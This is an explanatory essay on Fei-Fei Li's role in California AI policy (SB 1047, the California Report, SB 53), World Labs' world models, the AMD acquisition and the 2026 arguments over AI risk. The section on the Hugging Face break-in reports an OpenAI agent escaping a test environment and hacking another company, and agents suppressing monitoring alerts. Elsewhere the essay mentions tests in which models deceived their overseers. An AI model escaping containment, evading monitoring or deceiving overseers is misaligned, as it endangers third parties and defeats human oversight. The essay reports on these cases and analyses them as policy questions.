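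The critics are right that a founder should disclose her interests when she writes about a law that could affect her industry and that her investor is fighting. But the connection doesn't show that Andreessen Horowitz influenced the essay. Li had been asking for public computing since 2019 and for regulation of specific uses since 2023. It also doesn't show that her claims about the bill were wrong, which depends on the bill's text. Wiener's office had helped arrange Bengio's reply, which *Fortune* disclosed.

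### The veto and the Paris principles

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, his main reason was that the bill judged models by size, so it would miss small models in risky settings and burden large ones in harmless settings. This is close to Li's view, though it isn't evidence that she changed his mind. Newsom then asked Li to lead a report on how California should govern AI, with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

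While they were working on it, Li set out three principles for AI policy before the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. The first was that policy must rest on "science, not science fiction". According to Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li says AI policy must be based on ‘science’*, she wanted policymakers to look at AI as it is rather than at a future "utopia or apocalypse". She added that chatbots have no intentions, free will or consciousness.

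People disagree about which predictions of unprecedented events count as science. Li's slogan does not help settle this, since few people would argue for basing policy on science fiction. The California Report addresses the question directly.

### What the California Report recommends

The group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on March 18, 2025, and the final text on June 17. Li put her name to the report as a co-lead, but it is not a direct record of her opinions, because it has 23 named authors and its lead writers were Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take no position on any bill. They argue that evidence includes modeling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as well as observed harm. For example, they write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict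 that it would do extensive damage.

They draw on three main historical cases:

- The engineers who built the early internet designed it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the connected machines. It spread out of his control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Courts punished Morris, but the underlying weaknesses remained and became much harder to fix as the network grew.
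- Tobacco companies confirmed in private that smoking was harmful while paying to spread doubt in public. The first federal rule, in 1966, required one mild line of warning on each pack.
- Oil companies' scientists predicted global warming well, while the companies stressed uncertainty in public. Outside assessment could have exposed the gap.

Some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies disclose far more than tobacco and oil companies did. Bommasani and colleagues say they don't assume AI companies have the same motives. The tobacco and oil cases show why a government shouldn't depend on a company's own account of its product's risks, though they cannot show that AI will cause a disaster.

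Most of the California Report's recommendations therefore aim to make more information available. Developers should disclose where they get their data, how they manage safety and security, how they test models before release, and how people use the models afterward. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers scored an average of only 15% for openness about downstream effects. Independent researchers who test models in good faith should have legal protection, because companies' terms of service often let them ban or sue such researchers. Whistleblower protection should perhaps cover dangers that break no law, since a company can ignore its own safety policy without doing anything illegal.

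The group recommends mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, starting with a narrow definition of an incident so that officials aren't overwhelmed by trivial cases. It accepts a training compute threshold as an easy first filter but not as the only test, because training methods keep getting more efficient and compute is a poor predictor of how people will use a model. It also warns against thresholds based on general measures of company size, since a small firm can build an influential model.

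The group received more than 60 comments on the draft. Bloomberg Law's *AI Safety Advocates Split on Governor Newsom Panel's Report* (2025) reports that some safety advocates welcomed the proposed outside audits, while others wanted tougher rules. In the final version, the group strengthened its criticism of compute thresholds, discussed protection for whistleblowers who are not employees, and paid more attention to models that companies use internally. It did not propose a liability rule, although Arnold, Bullock and colleagues had sent it comments on liability and insurance in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (2025).

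In the most striking addition, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence of AI's contribution to weapons risks and loss of control had grown even since March. In May, Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that they were needed to prevent weapons misuse. OpenAI had reported in April that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The California Report also cited tests in which models deceived their overseers, but judged that none of these cases was likely to pose an immediate danger.

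Li had left such dangers out of her *Fortune* essay. The report separates harms with clear evidence, such as scams, bias and sexual deepfakes, from those with growing but incomplete evidence, such as biological attacks and loss of control, and recommends that policymakers prepare for both. But it also has the gap that Li had criticized in SB 1047. To keep to Newsom's request, it concentrates on frontier models and leaves out AI's effects on jobs. CalMatters noted that the draft didn't mention an earlier state report on how generative AI affects vulnerable communities.

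Li and 19 co-authors, including Bommasani, Chayes and Cuéllar, developed the argument in *Science* on July 31, 2025. They warned that industries had used calls for better evidence as an excuse for inaction, and suggested "if-then" rules that fix in advance what a government will do if certain evidence appears. Such rules are a practical way around the dispute between Li and Hinton, because people who disagree about whether a model will ever help build a weapon can still agree on what should happen if a test shows that it does. The journal disclosed Li's position at World Labs, which *Fortune* had not done.

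### What entered SB 53

Wiener used the report for his next bill. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how he amended SB 53 in July 2025 to include its findings. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after the veto. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) cites the working group by name and repeats some of its principles almost word for word, but the legislature did not adopt everything:

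| California Report | SB 53 |
| --- | --- |
| Publish safety practices and test results | Adopted for large developers, which must also follow their published plans |
| Disclose data sources and actual use | Left out, though a separate state law covers training data |
| Support outside assessment and protect independent researchers | Developers must disclose the role of outside evaluators but need not hire any; no protection for researchers |
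| Protect whistleblowers | Adopted for certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations |
| Collect incident reports from developers and users | Adopted, with a narrow definition of an incident |
| Avoid relying on compute alone or on company size | Mostly not followed |

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of cost. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares start-ups, a goal Li's group shared, but it could exempt a small company with a dangerous model from those duties.

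Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no shutdown rule, compulsory audit, or ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It keeps the plan for CalCompute and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

### The Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. On July 21, OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive, and wants a court to order changes to its practices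 and take any profits from them. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, likewise accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public. Public nuisance is a much older and broader claim than anything in SB 53, and it is unclear whether the complaint also relies on the new law.

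The break-in would not fit neatly under SB 53. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute each of those conditions. That definition might better fit another of Bonta's examples, OpenAI's October report that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. The law also forbids large developers to make misleading statements about their safety plans, which is close to Bonta's deception claim.

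SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly. It would have required a report within 72 hours whenever a covered model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. It would also have required the developer to take reasonable care, starting before training. No one can know whether this duty would have prevented the break-in, but it would have given Bonta a more direct claim than public nuisance if OpenAI had been careless.

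Li's group had already warned that companies' internal use of models needed oversight, and had concluded from the Morris case that without specific rules, courts end up applying general law after the damage is done. Bonta's suit could achieve more than Morris's prosecution did, because a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests its agents. But the order would come long after the break-in and would bind only OpenAI.

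## World Labs, AMD and the renewed argument over risk, 2024–2026

While California was debating SB 1047, Li was also running World Labs, which she co-founded in 2024 to work on spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive, reason about and act in three-dimensional space. The company builds world models, which generate or simulate environments that people or machines can explore or plan in.

### Why Li thinks language is not enough

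Li's case for the company starts with evolution. In an interview with the historian Stephen Kotkin, edited and published in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026), she traced intelligence back 500 million years to trilobites that began to sense light and tell predators from prey. Animals perceived and moved long before any of them used language, so she doubts that language is all there is to intelligence.

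That history doesn't show what engineers should build first. Evolution had no text to learn from, whereas a language model picks up a good deal of spatial knowledge from text by people who had seen and handled the world. Li's argument is stronger when she talks about what text leaves out. "The cup is near the edge of the table" is enough for a reader, but a robot hand also needs the distance to the cup, its weight, how slippery it is and which way the handle points. Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune (2026) that picking up a coffee mug is "much more complex than just predicting the next word in a sentence".

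"Language alone isn't sufficient for model development," Li wrote in September 2026, in a post quoted in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026). Few people would disagree, and the big developers no longer rely on language alone. Google's Gemini Omni Flash, for example, generates video. It is still unclear whether machines need a separate kind of model for the physical world, or whether the large labs will achieve the same result by adding more kinds of data to their existing models.

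### Rendering, simulation and planning

Different researchers mean different things by "world model". World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), which Li wrote with her team, sorts them using a standard picture from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by acting. An agent takes an action, and the action changes the state of the world, meaning the position, speed and properties of everything in it. The agent never sees the state directly. It gets only observations, such as the pixels from a camera, and chooses its next action from those. Li distinguishes three functions by the part of this loop that a model puts out:

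| Function | Output | What it does with a cup | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rendering | Observations, as pixels for people to look at | Draws the cup from a new angle | Can look right and be physically impossible |
| Simulation | State, as geometry and physics that software can use | Works out what happens when someone pushes the cup | Scarce 3D data, and results that differ from reality |
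| Planning | Actions | Chooses how a robot hand should pick the cup up | Works mostly in simplified laboratory settings |

Li considers simulation the most important of these, because a model that gets the geometry and physics right could in principle produce both the picture and the consequences of an action. A renderer produces only the picture, so it can generate a flawless drone shot of a city whose buildings fall apart when the viewer tries to drive between them.

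Marble, which World Labs opened to the public in November 2025, is partly a renderer and partly a simulator. It turns text, images, video or a spatial sketch into a 3D place that users can explore. It produces the place both as Gaussian splats, soft colored blobs that a computer can draw quickly from any angle, and as a collision mesh, a set of surfaces that physics software uses to detect collisions. Li told Bloomberg in August 2026 that film crews, game developers and Nvidia's robotics researchers were using Marble, according to *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕* (小小, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview.

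World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes the company's next, more ambitious model, Atlas. It takes in text, images, depth maps and exact camera positions, and treats video as a series of images. Like a language model, it produces one element at a time, each based on everything before it. It makes each picture as an image generator does, by starting from noise and cleaning it up in steps. Atlas also ties every image to a position in space, which helps it keep a scene consistent as the camera moves. It can produce a minute of video, a 3D scene, or the images and depth readings that a simulated robot's sensors would record as the robot crossed a room.

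This could matter most for training robots. Someone films a real room on a phone, software turns the footage into a simulation, and the robot practices there with different objects and lighting before it tries the real room. World Labs bought SceniX, a start-up working on such simulations, in July 2026. *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026), a conversation on the website of the investor Andreessen Horowitz, discusses why robots may need a fundamentally different kind of training from language models. One reason is that the internet is full of text and video but has few recordings of robots doing useful work.

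Some of World Labs' own tests of Atlas are stronger evidence than others. In one, human raters judged how well video models followed a planned camera movement. They chose Atlas over MiniMax H3 75% of the time and over Seedance 2.5 94% of the time. But Atlas received the path as exact coordinates, while the other two models, which don't accept coordinates, received a description in words. The test therefore mostly shows the benefit of accepting exact coordinates.

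The other test, of 3D reconstruction, is fairer. Each model got a few photographs with their camera positions and had to estimate where every pixel lies in space. Atlas was off by about 2.5% on average across seven datasets, compared with 2.9% for the best specialized open-source model, although one competitor beat it on one of the seven. An error of 2.5% is roughly 25 centimeters at ten meters, or a little over a centimeter at arm's length. That is accurate enough that a robot could find a doorway, but it might miss the handle of a cup. According to Radiance Fields' *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas*, the company published no paper, model card or code with the September announcement, which made the results hard for outsiders to check.

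Atlas also invents whatever the camera missed. Given one photograph of a garden, it reproduced the garden but made up the buildings around it, and it needed two more photographs to get the whole scene right. Invented details may suit a film director, but they could mislead an investigator reconstructing an accident. Li told Kotkin that technology for simulating worlds for robots and medicine can also produce deepfakes, and that lawyers, ethicists, policymakers and engineers should work together on defenses.

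Generated objects can also pass through themselves or come out at the wrong scale, which ruins the physics, and simulating cloth, fluids and solid objects together still takes a lot of computing power. Neither Marble nor Atlas outputs actions, so another program has to decide what the robot does. In August Li accepted a comparison between world models and the chatbots of 2019, and said her field was at a much earlier stage than language models.

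### The sale to AMD

World Labs had raised $230 million by October 2024, as Brice (2024) reports in *‘Godmother of AI’ wants everyone to have a place*. It announced another $1 billion in February 2026. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised AMD on that round, lists Nvidia, Autodesk and Fidelity among the other investors. AMD had invested in an earlier round, according to AMD's *Investing in World Labs*, and the two companies had been working since 2025 on training and running World Labs' models on AMD chips.

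On September 28, 2026, AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in stock. Li wrote that without a focused hardware effort, AI is inefficient and "remains trapped in the digital world". The cost of computing was probably a large part of the reason for the sale. World Labs expects Atlas to keep improving with more training compute, and its chief technology officer had said in August that the company had only about 50 people. It was competing with Google, which has its own chips and data centers. The sale closed on November 16. Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) reports that Li now answers directly to AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su.

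Li's current role at Stanford is less clear. The investor Reid Hoffman mentions in his Masters of Scale interview with her that she had taken a sabbatical to start World Labs. In October 2026, before the sale closed, the biography in the Hoover Institution's *Fei-Fei Li on Curiosity, Audacity, and the Quest for Artificial Intelligence* still listed her as a Stanford professor and a founding director of HAI. Being a founding director does not necessarily mean that she runs the institute today, and it is uncertain whether she has kept her professorship since joining AMD.

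This matters because HAI advises governments and has campaigned for public spending on computing, and AMD sells the chips. AMD paid for World Labs in shares, so Li presumably has a personal stake in demand for AMD's chips. She should disclose that stake whenever she writes about AI policy, especially after the criticism of her *Fortune* essay.

### AGI, extinction and who decides

Li sees little use for the term AGI, or artificial general intelligence, a loose name for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. She told Hoffman, an early backer of OpenAI, that AI and AGI "more or less mean the same thing for me". If so, a company that announces it is close to AGI has said very little that anyone can check. But researchers can still measure specific abilities without settling what counts as AGI, such as how long a programming job a model can finish on its own.

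Li objects to exaggerated hopes for AI as well as exaggerated fears. In October 2024 she called AI hype "so hyperbolic", and in her Paris principles she rejected both utopia and apocalypse. In the August 2026 Bloomberg interview she also criticized the people telling these stories. According to 小小, she named no company but said that Silicon Valley's talk of human extinction and of AGI ruling over people was distracting from real policy work. She added that anyone who claims to know better than everyone else what is best for humanity is dangerous. 小小 also reports that she partly blamed public unease on companies that discuss extinction while a few people control the models, the computing and the direction of research.

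Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had answered the same question differently a few days earlier. He denied that warnings from AI leaders were the main cause of public fear, and thought the industry deserved more blame for not yet delivering the benefits it had promised. PYMNTS's *World Labs CEO Says US Must Set Good Example on AI* cites Pew survey data showing that half of Americans are more worried than excited about AI in daily life, but the data don't show whether Li or Amodei is right. Li took some of the blame, saying "we've done a bad job communicating with the public".

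Li's point about power is good, but it fits poorly with her dismissal of extinction talk. Someone who fears losing control of AI has even more reason to object when a handful of companies decide how to build it. Li tends to present the two concerns as competing, though the same rules on outside testing and disclosure would help with both.

### "Augment" and "replace"

On work, Li mostly objects to the word "replace." 凤凰网's *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026), a Chinese version of an interview she gave before the AMD deal, reports that she dislikes hearing it used about AI and wants people to think of AI as augmenting them. She added that this was at least her hope for AI. That qualification matters because changing the word won't change how many people an employer hires.

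In August Li said that AI gives people dignity and agency when it helps them do something new, but takes both away when it is about to replace them at work. She told Kotkin that higher productivity doesn't automatically mean shared prosperity, and that it pained her to see teachers left behind.

Marble is a good test of the distinction between augmenting and replacing workers. It clearly augments directors, who can now film actors in front of any place they can imagine. But Li says that it also greatly reduces the time and resources a production needs, and some of that time was paid work for people who built sets and modeled scenery. Whether Marble augments or replaces workers depends on whose job one considers, and on whether cheaper production leads studios to make more films. Engineers can aim for Li's goal of augmentation, but protecting set builders would take decisions by employers,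 unions and governments.

### The warnings of 2026

Three weeks before Bloomberg published Li's criticism, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better AI. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety (September 2026) reports in *AISN #81* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk.

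These warnings don't match Li's picture very well. The letter's signers were asking a government to act, which is the kind of policy work she says extinction talk crowds out. Coxon was criticizing the company he had just left, so his warning is hard to see as advertising for it. The warnings don't establish how large the danger is. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment, and 1,100 signatures show that concern is common inside the companies, not that it is justified. Still, Li can no longer treat the subject as mainly a thought experiment for academics, as she did in 2023.

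Language-based models have also kept improving. Li told Bloomberg that language alone could not sustain scientific discovery. In November 2026, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The same month, OpenAI showed in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, which are three-dimensional objects, by reasoning and writing code.

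Li's supporters could reply that mathematics is where such a model should do best, because a proof consists of symbols. The protein work still used specialized models to help supply sequences and choose candidates, and a laboratory to test them. A system that struggles to pick up a mug can't run a power station or a chip factory without people, and those people can refuse. Li made a similar point to Hinton in Toronto. Her supporters could add that a few companies currently set the pace of AI, and that rules written with those companies' help might mainly protect them from competitors. On this view, people should settle who makes decisions about AI before settling how fast to develop it.

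This is a reasonable answer to anyone who expects AI to take over the physical economy soon. It is a weaker answer to the July letter, because automated AI research needs code and computing power but no physical skill. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face didn't need physical skill either. The reply is also awkward for Li, because if AI's clumsiness in the physical world helps keep people in charge, World Labs and AMD are working to remove that protection.

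Li's own policy work offers a better way to respond to the letter. Under the "if-then" rules she and her co-authors proposed in *Science*, a government could promise to slow AI development, but only if it had some means of doing so. 小小 sums up Li's August position as opposing a halt to AI while calling for science-based governance in which more people take part. Building the tools to pace AI development would be compatible with that position.

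### Military AI

Two weeks after joining AMD, Li returned to the subject of military AI, which had caused her so much trouble at Google. Walter Isaacson asked her on his podcast whether it was more dangerous for the military to use AI or for technology companies to withdraw from national security work. Gioino reports that she declined to take a side, saying there was no single answer. She said it was "hardly pragmatic and realistic" to imagine that AI would stay out of defense, because people have fought with every tool they ever made, from stones to airplanes. She also said, "Sometimes we need that to defend peace," and that at other times people need to control AI so that it doesn't hurt anyone unnecessarily.

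Gioino calls this a shift from Li's 2018 statement on weaponized AI, but that statement was about what she would refuse to do. In 2026 she was mostly predicting what armies will do, and she could expect them to use AI weapons while still declining to build any.

But in her remark about defending peace, Li goes beyond prediction and accepts that some military uses are justified. Her public position has changed, though her beliefs may have changed less, since her 2018 emails show that she backed the Maven contract. Others in the industry have also shifted, including Google, which dropped its pledge to avoid weapons from its AI principles in 2025.

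In her answer to Isaacson, Li did not say whether she would still refuse such work herself. Such work was easier to avoid when she was building tools for film and games. A drone navigating a building needs much the same spatial intelligence as a household robot, and AMD's chips can run the software for either.
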